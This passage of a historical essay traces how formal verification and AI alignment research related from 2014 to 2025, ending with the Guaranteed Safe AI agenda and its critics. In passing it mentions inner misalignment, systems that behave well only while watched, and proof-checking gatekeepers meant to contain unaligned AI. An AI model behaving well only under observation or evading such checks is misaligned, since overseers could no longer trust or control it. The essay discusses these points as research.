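It may also explain why Christiano liked verification so much. Ordinary training tells developers how a system behaves in the cases they have tried, but it can't rule out a catastrophic failure in a new situation. Developers can have an adversary, either a person or a program, search for such failures, but it won't find them all. Christiano saw verification as a response to this limit. He was "generally pretty psyched" about it and wanted researchers to learn how to apply it to richer kinds of specifications.

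A verifier used in this way needs a description of what would count as a catastrophe, not of everything people value. This is a safety property in the old sense, and it should be easier to write than a complete objective, though nobody in the exchange tried to write it. A rule against killing people is clear enough in English, but a formal version still has to connect to whatever the system uses to represent people.

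Christiano guessed he was less optimistic than Kohli overall. He estimated a tens-of-percent chance that people would get AI wrong and lose most of the value of the future. They also disagreed about which work helps. Kohli saw little distinction between making AI systems safe and making them good. Christiano thought the average AI project speeds up solutions and dangers about equally, so people who care about the long term should choose their problems carefully.

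### Three cases for verification

A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum was pessimistic about how useful careers in formal verification would be for AI safety. It distinguished three cases: people can specify what they need from an AI system formally, only informally, or not at all.

If people have a formal specification, a verifier can do its usual work, and the remaining questions are about effort and scale. If they have only an informal one, someone has to translate it, and a proof is only as good as the translation. "Drive carefully near schools" might become a limit of 20 miles per hour, which a verifier can check, but a driver could keep to the limit and still ignore a child in the road. If they have no specification, the verifier has nothing to check the system against.

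Pessimism makes sense if a whole AI system has to fall into one of these cases, but the people in the earlier conversations mostly divided systems into parts. Klein's drone has a formal specification for when to fly home and perhaps none for its cleverer behavior. Muehlhauser would have verified the core but not the vision software. A career in verification could still be useful for the parts that can be formally specified, but how useful depends on whether the worst failures would come from those parts.

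### A theorem prover that trusts itself, with help

One of the first joint projects was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, a theorem-proving researcher then at Cambridge. They worked in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), and avoided the question of specifications.

They worked on the obstacle that Soares and Fallenstein had described, that an AI system can't prove that a successor using the same logic will reason soundly. To approve a successor that acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe, the system needs the principle

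if φ is provable, then φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the principle implies that nobody can prove 0 = 1, and therefore that the logic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent logic like HOL can't prove this about itself.

Fallenstein and Kumar got around the obstacle by adding an assumption. The argument goes:

1. Assume that a certain extremely large infinite set exists, which HOL cannot prove.
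2. Use this set to build a model of HOL inside HOL, meaning a collection of mathematical objects that obeys all of HOL's rules.
3. Everything that HOL can prove is true in this model.
4. Show that φ has the same meaning inside the model as outside it.
5. Therefore, if φ is provable, φ is true.

Their software produces the proof needed for the fourth step, which would be laborious to write by hand for each statement. The resulting system can trust a successor that reasons in plain HOL, but not yet one that makes the same extra assumption, so each generation would have to assume less than the one before. A system that started with ten such assumptions, each stronger than the last, could approve about ten generations before it ran out. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore also assumed an infinite hierarchy of these sets, and used it to implement model polymorphism, a technique designed for verifying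 systems that can replace themselves.

MIRI provided the problem and the idea of model polymorphism, and research on theorem provers provided HOL4 and a way to reason about HOL inside itself. The project did not test an AI system, and "safe" can mean any property the user supplies, so researchers who disagreed completely about whether anyone could define safety could still have worked on it together. Kumar later moved closer to the problem of objectives. By 2019 he was at DeepMind, where Wiblin and Harris list him among the contributors to research on agents that avoid harmful side effects.

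### Learning a reward from comparisons

Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia at Berkeley combined the fields in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), which did concern what people want. Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia had written the verified AI agenda a year earlier, and Dragan had co-written the CIRL paper.

They wanted to learn how somebody would like a car to drive. People may be unable to demonstrate an aggressive maneuver, and they find it hard to give a maneuver a numerical score, but they can usually watch two and say which they prefer. The researchers assumed that the reward for a run ξ is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars,

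R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ).

Here Φ(ξ) is a list of numbers that describes the run, unlike the yes/no property Φ of the verifiers, and w is the list of unknown weights. If φ is the difference between the features of run A and run B, the chance that the person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−w · φ)).

Suppose there are only two features, speed and distance, and two equally likely kinds of person. A hurried person gives speed a weight of 0.8 and distance a weight of 0.2, and a cautious person does the reverse. The program shows two runs, A and B. Run A is two units faster but two units closer to the next car. The hurried person has a 77% chance of preferring A, and the cautious person has a 23% chance. If the answer is A, the chance that the person is hurried rises from 50% to 77%. A second such answer raises it to 92%.

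The program would learn nothing from some questions. If A were two units faster and also two units farther from the next car, for example, both kinds of person would prefer it with 88% probability. Sadigh and colleagues therefore had the program create each pair of runs itself. It searches for a pair for which either answer would rule out as many of the remaining candidate weights as possible, using only runs that a car could physically drive.

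In a driving simulator, this method found the right weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not create new runs for them. The researchers also tried it with real people. They proved a bound on the number of questions needed, under the assumptions of their model.

The idea of inferring a reward from people's choices came from work on robots and value learning. The search for informative runs is similar to what Dreossi and colleagues did in the same year, but they searched a simulator for dangerous runs that violated a requirement, while this search looks for runs that help determine what the requirement should be. People still choose the features, so if they leave out how smoothly the car brakes, the learned reward won't account for it, however many comparisons they make.

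### Learning a rule instead

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Seshia and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, adapting inverse reinforcement learning, a value-learning tool, to infer the yes/no properties used in formal methods.

They also preferred yes/no properties because people can combine them predictably. Suppose a robot has learned from one set of demonstrations that touching lava loses it 5 points, and from another that reaching a charger earns it 8. If the two rewards are added, a robot whose only route to the charger crosses one square of lava gains 3 points by taking it. If the robot has instead learned "never touch lava" and "reach a charger", joining them with "and" still forbids the lava.

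Properties of this kind can also depend on what happened earlier. In one of their tasks, a robot that has stepped in water has to dry off before it recharges, so the same charger is allowed on one run and forbidden on another. A reward that depends only on the robot's current square can't express this unless the designer thinks to include whether the robot is wet in its state.

But a combined property such as "never touch lava and reach a charger" doesn't rank the failures, and neither does the task with the fire in Abel and colleagues' grid. This matters if lava surrounds every charger, because then no route satisfies both requirements.

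## Did the disagreement about specifications keep the two fields apart?

Joint projects like these were rare, but between 2015 and 2019 some researchers from both fields signed the same letter, received funding from the same program and cited each other's papers.

### How far apart they were

In January 2015, Russell and colleagues published an open letter that called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial" and listed formal methods among the fields that should contribute. More than 8,000 people signed it. They included Moshe Vardi, a leading verification researcher; Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein from MIRI; and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), about the risks of smarter-than-human AI.

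The research priorities attached to the letter put verification and validity next to each other, followed by security and control. Russell and colleagues cited the seL4 team, Kathleen Fisher's DARPA program, Platzer and Tacchella, and also Bostrom and at least six MIRI reports. Both the short-term and long-term halves of their list cover verification and validity, with seL4 in the first and the problem of a system that has to verify its own successor in the second. Their main division was therefore between present and future systems, not between proving things and deciding what to prove.

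The Future of Life Institute then funded both kinds of work. Revathi Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. Three of the projects aimed to learn people's preferences from their behavior, and MIRI also received a grant. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the total at $6.5 million.

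At least three grants were for formal verification. The Future of Life Institute recommended $200,000 for Platzer's project, "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems". Ramana Kumar, who worked with Fallenstein on theorem proving, was to get $36,750 for "Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning", according to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* lists $100,813 for a Stanford project, "Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems". Together, the three grants make up about 5% of the program's funding.

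Aiken wanted to prove that programs update their beliefs according to the laws of probability. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive then has about a 9% chance of being ill. A program with a bug might return 12%, which looks plausible, so testers could easily miss the error. Trying to prove the program correct would expose the error, and the laws of probability already provide the specification, so nobody has to decide what people value to write it.

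Another grantee in the grant program worked on what people mean when they give software a short description of a program to write. Such software tends to take the description literally. Given the requirement "word that starts with the letter a", it might return just "a". The sorting program that returns an empty list has the same fault.

The evidence from citations is more mixed. Seshia and colleagues wrote the first version of their verified AI paper in response to a call from a June 2016 workshop at Carnegie Mellon on safety and control for AI. They described their approach as complementary to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and others. They also cited the open letter, but none of their 55 references is to work by MIRI or Bostrom.

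*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also refers to the other field. Its section on related efforts describes researchers who study the safety of systems that interact with the physical world, the tradition Platzer and Seshia belong to. It says these researchers had not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible".

A missing citation can mean that researchers rejected a body of work, thought it irrelevant or had never read it. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, wrote in its proposal to the grant program that researchers on beneficial AI were "often unaware of efforts in complementary fields". It was asking for money for workshops to bring them together, so it had a reason to stress this. Ignorance also can't be the full explanation for the people who signed the letter or spoke to Muehlhauser.

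### The case for specifications

Some researchers gave the lack of a specification as a reason for not attempting proofs, which is some evidence that it kept the fields apart. The clearest example is *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017), a set of slides for a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. The slides include the line "Proofs are premature: specifications for AI still unclear" and, near the end, under the heading "Formal Methods for AI", "Specifications Needed!" Kumar came from theorem proving and Fallenstein from MIRI, so people from both fields made this complaint.

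Steinhardt had earlier told a funder much the same thing, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015). He said that computer scientists could verify only specific, low-level requirements, such as that a number stays within a range or that a program can't read data without permission, and that they lacked the mathematics to state complicated requirements about the real world. Even simple requirements can miss something. For example, a program may meet its specification for keeping a secret, yet an attacker may work out the secret from how long the program takes to run. Steinhardt expected this problem to get worse as systems interacted more with the world, because it would become harder to say which details matter.

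These statements describe a missing specification, not a disagreement about specifications. In their 2019 exchange, Kohli and Shah both thought that advanced AI lacked an adequate specification, and Seshia and colleagues had listed specification among their own unsolved problems. Since researchers mostly agreed on this point, disagreement about it can hardly explain why they stayed apart. But the missing specification could still have limited joint work, because researchers must state a property before they can prove it.

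The disagreement did not entirely prevent work that joined the two fields. Fallenstein and Kumar let the user decide what "safe" means, and Sadigh and colleagues wrote their paper about learning the missing specification from drivers. In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, an interview with Kumar after the move to DeepMind, Creighton (2019) reports that researchers can mostly sidestep questions about what is morally right when they work on the technical problems. This needn't contradict the slides, because a proof needs some specification but not necessarily one of morality. The interview does suggest that an unclear specification did not make it much harder to change fields.

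The disagreement about specifications is therefore a fairly strong explanation for why so few people tried to prove anything about advanced AI, but a much weaker one for why the two groups read and cited each other so little.

### Division of labor

MIRI gave a different reason in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to work on problems that were tractable, uncrowded, specific to aligned systems, and unsafe to leave to future AI systems. They left out program verification "primarily because a vibrant community is already actively studying the topic". They called verification crucial and did not say it was pointless until somebody solved value specification.

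This is better evidence than exists for most of the other explanations, because the people who made the choice gave their reason at the time. Verification arguably failed two of their other tests too. It helps with any important software, not just aligned systems, and people can safely let an untrusted machine search for a proof, as long as they check the result with a trusted program.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand exactly what problem a system should solve, and why a particular system would solve it. They thought researchers could start on the first question, but that the second had to wait until somebody could build smarter-than-human systems.

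MIRI compared its work on general intelligence to chess programming. Before writing a chess program, a programmer needs a rule that defines checkmate and the idea of a game tree. In principle, the program could list every legal move, every reply to it and so on until the game ends, then work backward to find the best first move. No computer can do this for a whole game of chess, but the idea explains what a practical program approximates. MIRI hoped to find the equivalent for general intelligence. A verifier would become useful later, once there was a program to check.

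But the existence of a "vibrant community" can't explain why alignment researchers left the verification of neural networks alone. In 2014, program verification mostly meant proving things about code that people had written. Verifying neural networks wasn't a crowded subject, and Russell and colleagues cited only three works on it in their research priorities. The community's existence also doesn't explain why Seshia and colleagues left out MIRI's problems, since they gave no reason for doing so.

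Fallenstein co-wrote both the 2014 program and the 2017 slides. The two reasons are compatible, because who should do the verification is a separate question from whether anybody could do it yet. Division of labor probably explains MIRI's decision well, but there is little evidence that anyone else decided on that basis.

### Cars and superintelligence

Perhaps the fields studied different machines. If so, verification researchers would have engaged with alignment work on existing systems and passed over work on superintelligence, regardless of the views on objectives in either. The references in the verified AI paper fit this explanation well. Both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and MIRI's reports are partly about systems with faulty objectives, but Seshia and colleagues cited only *Concrete Problems*, which concerned the machine learning systems of the day. The paper by Sadigh and colleagues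 also fits, since it was about cars.

MIRI used the word "aligned" only for smarter-than-human systems. Seshia and colleagues wrote that they were applying their principles with "a special focus on semi-autonomous driving". A researcher trying to make a car brake in time has no obvious use for a theory of how an agent should reason about its more intelligent successor.

The explanation that the two fields studied different systems may describe the same fact as the explanation that only one of them could write its specifications. Engineers can write a requirement for a car, such as a minimum distance, but not for an artificial general.

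The joint projects provide a little evidence on this question. Sadigh and colleagues lacked a specification but worked on an ordinary car, while Fallenstein and Kumar had very advanced AI in mind but took the specification as given. So neither the lack of a specification nor a focus on very advanced AI was enough by itself to prevent a joint project. Neither project addressed a very advanced system that had no specification, but with so few projects, this could easily be a coincidence.

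The case that working on different systems kept the two fields apart seems strong, at least for the verification side, but it is an inference from what people worked on and cited. Seshia and colleagues did not explain why they cited Amodei and his co-authors but not Bostrom.

### Networks that nobody could model

A verifier needs a model of the system, S, and modern machine learning made that model hard to build. In ordinary software verification, S is a program that somebody can read. Seshia and colleagues thought that a neural network with "thousands of parameters" could be hard to model even if its developers froze it after training. If it kept learning, engineers would have to repeat or extend the proof whenever new data changed the network.

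This fits the remark in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that formal verification is often not feasible for modern systems. The remark doesn't give a reason, so it could refer to the size of the networks, the lack of a specification or both. Still, the alignment researchers who made it worked with neural networks, and they described verification as often infeasible rather than saying that verifiers had the wrong goal.

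*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports a similar limit in verification research. Most existing safety proofs for physical systems concerned classical controllers described by a few quantities, such as a car's position and speed for a simple braking controller. A controller that learns directly from a camera receives millions of numbers. The paper still calls pessimism "premature" and proposes giving the vision system its own safety specification and using a controller that reasons with symbols and adjusts its model of the world as it runs.

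*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which the Future of Life Institute wrote with help from MIRI, considers the possibility that proofs will be "prohibitively expensive" for the teams closest to building superintelligence. In that case, better software engineering might reduce the danger more than proofs would. For example, the survey suggests that programming languages should stop with an error when a number grows too large to store, instead of continuing with a wrong value.

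Tools probably best explain why alignment researchers who used machine learning did not also use verifiers. They explain less about MIRI in 2014, because its research program was not about neural networks. The two obstacles persisted together. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) mentions "serious scalability challenges" in the same sentence as properties that depend on meaning and usually have no formula.

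### Inner misalignment

Inner misalignment gave alignment researchers a reason to doubt that even a correct specification would be enough. This should have pushed them toward verification, as it did Christiano. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post that grew out of research at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, worries about a system that performs well in training but still behaves unacceptably on some later input. To rule this out, developers would have to show that

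for every input x, the system's behavior on x is acceptable.

The post follows Christiano in accepting any system that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, so developers would not need a full account of human values. The requirement that the system always behave acceptably has the same form as the properties that Katz and colleagues checked for aircraft networks. High average performance is not enough to meet it, because a system that fails on one input in a million can have a nearly perfect average.

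So this is a weak explanation for the separation. Christiano and others lacked a verifier that worked on large networks and a formula for "acceptable", so the question is again about tools and specifications.

### Money, conferences and time

The two fields had different funders. Seshia and colleagues thanked the US National Science Foundation, a defense fellowship for graduate students, and a research center sponsored by DARPA and the semiconductor industry. Open Philanthropy put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, at about $1 million each. It described the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals as the first to explicitly offer mainstream academics money for AI safety. A verification professor who became interested in advanced AI before 2015 presumably had few places to apply for funding.

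The grant program is a rough test of how much money mattered, because a shared funder should have drawn the research together if separate funding had been the main obstacle. In the first year, Platzer's group used its grant mainly to improve KeYmaera X, the successor to its earlier verification tool. The group found ways to reuse a proof when one part of a system is equivalent to another, which would speed up large proofs like the one for ACAS X. It presented this work at conferences on proofs and physical systems and at a workshop on safe AI at Carnegie Mellon in April 2016. For the second year, the group planned to build models of systems that use AI.

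That is a reasonable order to work in, but it didn't bring Platzer's group much closer to value specification. Open Philanthropy, which had contributed $1,186,000 to the program, later grew more concerned about proposals that nominally addressed AI safety but continued what the researchers would have done anyway. It did not name any projects, so it is unclear whether it meant the verification grants. The test is also weak because the grants were small. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a graduate student to cost.

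The two fields' different time horizons also mattered, but mostly because they went with different kinds of system. Soares and Fallenstein were preparing for machines that might be decades away, while Seshia and colleagues expected to report results on driving within years. In 2015, Steinhardt thought that excitement about machine learning was drawing the most talented researchers away from computer security, which he took to include formal verification. That would have left fewer people to work on the hard problem of stating complicated requirements.

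All this probably made the separation worse, but how much is a guess. The evidence consists of budgets, acknowledgments and lists of talks, not statements by people who wanted to work in the other field and couldn't.

### If somebody had supplied the specification in 2017

If somebody had solved value specification in 2017, the most convenient form of the answer would have been a function V that takes a complete description of what happens in the world and returns 1 if the outcome is acceptable by human values and 0 if it isn't. Could verification researchers who were given V have used it to prove that a neural network of the day was safe?

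A value specification V would replace the property Φ, but the verifier would still need a model of the system, S, and a model of its environment, E. Katz and colleagues' solver was slow even on small neural networks for aircraft, and photo-recognition networks were far larger.

The environment model E might have been an even bigger problem. A driving network returns numbers, while V applies to events such as a collision, so somebody has to describe how the numbers lead to the events. Seshia and colleagues thought it might be impossible even to define all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic. Engineers could make the model loose enough to let a pedestrian appear anywhere at any moment, but the verifier would then reject every car that moves.

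A model that leaves things out is worse, because the proof may succeed and still be wrong about the real system. Soares and Fallenstein retell a real case in which a program searched for a circuit to produce an oscillating signal. The circuit it found used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would not have included those computers. Correctly defining "oscillating signal" would not have helped anyone foresee the radio.

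Even a verifier that could handle all this would often have found that the system failed its specification. If one of the tiny image changes that make networks misclassify caused a car to hit somebody, V would return 0 for that run, and the verifier would report a counterexample. The counterexample would be useful to developers, but finding it wouldn't make the car safe.

Kumar and Fallenstein's project comes close to a real version of this test. They worked with Botworld, a grid governed by fixed rules in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram each other. "Safe" could mean something as simple as a particular robot surviving. In each agent, an untrusted program suggests an action and supplies a proof that the action is no worse than a default, such as standing still. A small trusted program checks the proof, and the agent takes the action only if the proof is valid.

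In Botworld, researchers had a complete description of the world, a clear requirement, and an agent they had designed for proofs. Kumar and Fallenstein still found the work harder than they had expected. They estimated that it would take another four person-years, on top of more than 25 for the tools it relied on. Much of the difficulty came from self-reference, since each proof has to contain a copy of Botworld, including the agent's goal, inside the logic. A network that labels photographs would not need this, so their estimate gives little indication of how long it would take to verify one. But the proof was still years away even though the specification was available.

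V would have been more useful for small systems. When Katz and colleagues found that a network that advises aircraft broke one of their requirements, they had to decide for themselves whether the behavior was acceptable. With V and a good model of how aircraft move, they could have checked whether its advice ever led to a bad outcome.

It would also have helped with testing. Suppose developers run a system n times under realistic conditions and V returns 1 every time. If the true failure rate were ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 3/ε. So 3,000 clean runs are good evidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 runs, but ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion. These calculations assume that later runs resemble the tests, which would be false for a system that behaves well only while people watch.

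If researchers had instead had a verifier that could instantly check any property of any network, DeepMind's verification team could have used it immediately to check large image networks for robustness. Alignment researchers could have checked any property they knew how to state in terms of a network's inputs and outputs, but they didn't know how to state "beneficial" that way. To prove what they most wanted to prove, they would also have needed the value specification, V, and a model of the world. V alone would have been useful first to the people who trained and tested AI systems, since they could have used it without a proof.

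## What became of the disagreement when both sides wrote one agenda?

In May 2024, Clark Barrett, who had helped verify the aircraft networks, coauthored a paper with Stuart Russell, who saw very little chance that people could write down their objectives completely. The paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals for systems with a quantitative guarantee of safety. It listed seven earlier agendas as central examples, including the 2022 version of the verified AI paper and Russell's work on provably beneficial machines. These two Berkeley programs had differed widely on what Φ should be.

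Seshia, Barrett, Jeannette Wing and Alessandro Abate came from formal methods. Russell, Stephen Omohundro, David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse had worked on alignment. Skalse had also helped compare the 17 ways of writing objectives. Some of the other nine authors fit neither group well, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Joseph Halpern, who studies logic and causation.

Bengio, Russell, Dalrymple and the physicist Max Tegmark said the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park was a key cause of the paper, because they learned there how similar their agendas were. It is a little surprising that they didn't know this earlier, since all four had published on the subject. None of them was mainly a verification researcher, so the initiative seems to have come from outside formal methods.

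### The stronger claim that came first

Tegmark and Omohundro, who both co-wrote the agenda, had made a stronger claim a year earlier. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argued that proof was the only path to guaranteed control of AGI, because even a superintelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible. They wanted powerful software to carry a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware that runs only software with such a proof. Drones, chip factories and DNA synthesizers would also check proofs before acting. Checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it is very hard, and one existing proof checker has only 300 lines of code.

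Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discover an algorithm, write the specification, generate code that meets it, and prove that the code does. They wanted humans to write the specification, with help from AGI. But they called the last two steps the "two really hard steps", which is almost the reverse of what alignment researchers had been arguing since 2014.

They could say this partly because they put off the hardest specifications. They wanted to work on requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, before worrying about "don't drive humanity extinct". That is a sensible place to start, although even this requirement would let in a thief with a stolen password. But they also wrote that anyone who wants an AGI that never lies should impose that requirement and run only versions that provably obey it. Nobody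 has a formula for "never lies", so writing that specification looks at least as hard as the proof.

### What a guarantee consists of

The 2024 paper is more careful. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system by four things: a policy π, a world model m, a safety specification ψ and a verifier V. The specification gives every combination of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1,

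ψ(π, m),

which could be the probability that the system causes an accident. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range. Ideally, the public would decide together how much risk to accept.

These closely resemble the three inputs from 2016, with π in place of S, m in place of E, and ψ in place of Φ. The answer can now be a probability instead of a yes or no, and the world model may give a set of probabilities when nobody knows the right one. Suppose a car passes a pedestrian who might step into the road, and the world model puts the probability of that anywhere from 0 to 2%. If the car fails to stop in one such case out of 100, the chance of a collision lies between 0 and 0.02%, and the guarantee has to use 0.02%. With the older, looser kind of environment model, the verifier would have rejected the car.

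The world model may still be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again.

The verifier doesn't need any information about the AI system's goals. Even if the system has learned entirely the wrong goal, it can act only on proposals that pass the check. This is how the agenda deals with inner misalignment, which it lists among the main reasons for concern. The approach also removes the need to prove anything about the inside of a very large neural network.

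### Harms to avoid, not everything people value

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways to obtain a safety specification from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The examples here are for a household robot.

| Level | Where the specification comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is none | The robot just does its chores |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuitions | People watch the robot and vote |
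| 2 | An opaque AI system interprets ordinary language | "Don't hurt anyone" |
| 3 | People write formulas for a few manageable properties | The arm never exceeds half a meter per second |
| 4 | People write the logic, and neural networks supply some concepts | "Stay a meter away from children", with a network that recognizes children |
| 5 | AI writes the parts, and people check all of them | 500 rules about kitchens |
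| 6 | People write formulas for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of harm |
| 7 | The specification covers everything people might want, in every context | A complete account of human values |

Most of the earlier dispute fits on this scale. Dreossi and colleagues' minimum distance for a car belongs at level 3. Kohli hoped that systems would learn part of their specification from people, which is close to level 4. Level 7 is the full objective that alignment researchers thought nobody could write, and a system can qualify as guaranteed safe well below that level.

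Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the paper, wrote in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach is more conservative than specifying human preferences wholesale, because it specifies which states of the world a system may enter and which it must avoid. She described it as safety engineering for containing a powerful system that may not be aligned at all, and did not claim that it would solve alignment in the ambitious sense.

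Sometimes even the list of forbidden states can be short. Ammann described a version of the two-controller design that Klein had recommended to MIRI, in which the verifier checks only that the simple controller could still recover if it took control a step or two from now. For example, a drone may fly anywhere as long as it has enough battery to get home.

The paper also has a technical answer to the worry about strong optimization. A system must be able to satisfy a safety specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for a higher score. But Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a stand-in for harm that works in ordinary situations may fail once a capable system optimizes for it, so the specification may still need to be very accurate.

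An appendix gives a possible definition of harm. Every outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default utility, which is the utility a person could normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome.

A system that must not cause harm doesn't have to make anybody's life as good as possible. Suppose a robot hands someone tea that is too hot, and it burns them. The burn has a utility of 0.3, the default is 0.7, and waiting five minutes would have given 0.8, so the robot caused harm. If it brings no tea and the person stays at 0.7, it causes no harm, even though cooler tea would have given them 0.8.

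The definition narrows the question of values, but people still have to answer it by choosing the numbers. Suppose an AI doctor gives a very sick patient careless treatment, which results in a utility of 0.3 when good treatment would have given 0.9. The careless treatment did no harm if the default is what happens to such patients without a doctor, say 0.2, but it did harm if the default is competent care.

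### Writing the requirement for a DNA synthesizer

One of the paper's eight examples is an AI system that screens orders for DNA and similar molecules. It should reject sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxic chemicals, and accept sequences that are good for human health. To write down this rule, people would have to define a pathogen, decide what "could help" covers, and set an acceptable level of risk. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the world model only as the relationship between molecular structures and pathology.

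Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected to an earlier version of the proposal, which would have required synthesizers to prove that DNA is safe for humans. He compared this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Andrew Dickson, also a critic, thought that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating an entire body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells.

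Two advocates replied by changing the requirement. Ammann proposed to check only whether a virus could get into a human cell, by modeling how each protein the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 5,000 surface proteins, there would be 50,000 pairs to check, each modeled within a tiny patch of membrane. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, proposed an even simpler requirement. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to be provably unable to make anything else.

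| Requirement for each sequence | What the world model has to contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It can't harm people | Human bodies, and whatever people might do with the product | Nobody can build the model, and "harm" needs a definition |
| It can't help a virus enter a human cell | Pairs of viral and human proteins | It blocks some useful gene therapies and misses poisons |
| It is on the approved list | The machine, and the ways to tamper with it | It blocks every new sequence until the board approves it |

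Omohundro wrote that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe. Their 2023 paper is at least ambiguous about this, since it describes an AI that would not synthesize biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". The approved list looks like the most practical of the three, because a machine can compare two strings of letters without a theory of disease, though the board still has to judge what is dangerous.

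### Can anybody model enough of the world?

Many of the objections Ammann answered came from Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson's main argument was that a proof applies to a simplified model, not to the world. For example, when engineers verified the software for a Mars lander, their proofs did not cover the landing itself. Dickson added that even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, and nobody has those for a human body.

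Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model predicts only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees, the prediction can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature, and it may be enough for the proof. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a safer mode when they differ.

This is a good answer when somebody can find and defend such a limit. Ammann's example of a useful simplification is less convincing as support for guarantees. A Google DeepMind robot learned table tennis entirely in a simulation that represented the soft rubber on the paddle with three extra springs, and could then play real matches against people. But as Ammann acknowledged, nobody had proved how far the springs could differ from real rubber.

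Dickson also thought the advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe correctly replied that the 2024 paper calls for a limit on the probability of harm, although Dickson's description does fit some of what Tegmark and Omohundro had written. But allowing for failure may not make the model much easier to build. Showing that a new virus has at most a 1% chance of being dangerous probably requires nearly as much knowledge of biology as ruling out the danger entirely.

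Dalrymple and colleagues compare the state of AI with the early days of bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers wrote the bridge-building rules for other engineers who want bridges to stay up. A designer who secretly wanted a bridge to fall could probably follow every rule and still design one that would. A system that searches hard for the cheapest design the rules allow might find the same weakness in them by accident, which is a long-standing alignment problem.

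Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help soon enough with models and specifications, which have to come first. Ammann thought AI assistants could suggest requirements, point out contradictions and find surprising cases, with people checking the results. They disagreed about how much this would help, but neither thought proof would remain the main obstacle, as Tegmark and Omohundro had described it a year before.

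### From property to reality

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool with around a million users. He distinguished four levels: a property that should always be true, a specification of what the system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. Something can go wrong between any two neighboring levels.

At a supermarket checkout, for example, the property is that customers never pay too much, and the specification is that the total equals the sum of the scanned prices. If the store promised a discount, the specification doesn't capture the property. The code may also round the sum incorrectly, and someone may have put the wrong label on the cheese. A proof that the code follows the specification catches only the rounding error. Testing with Hypothesis skips the specification and checks the code directly against the property on many generated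 inputs. This might also catch the missing discount, but it can't show that no errors remain.

Hatfield-Dodds thought that a world model just replaces one problem with another, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts them in writing so that others can challenge them. That is an advantage, though the assumptions could still be false.

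He also argued that formal methods can't reason about networks with billions of parameters. Ammann largely agreed and said the guarantees would be about the outputs and the world model instead. Omohundro likewise wanted a "gatekeeper" that lets a network's proposal through only if it comes with a valid proof.

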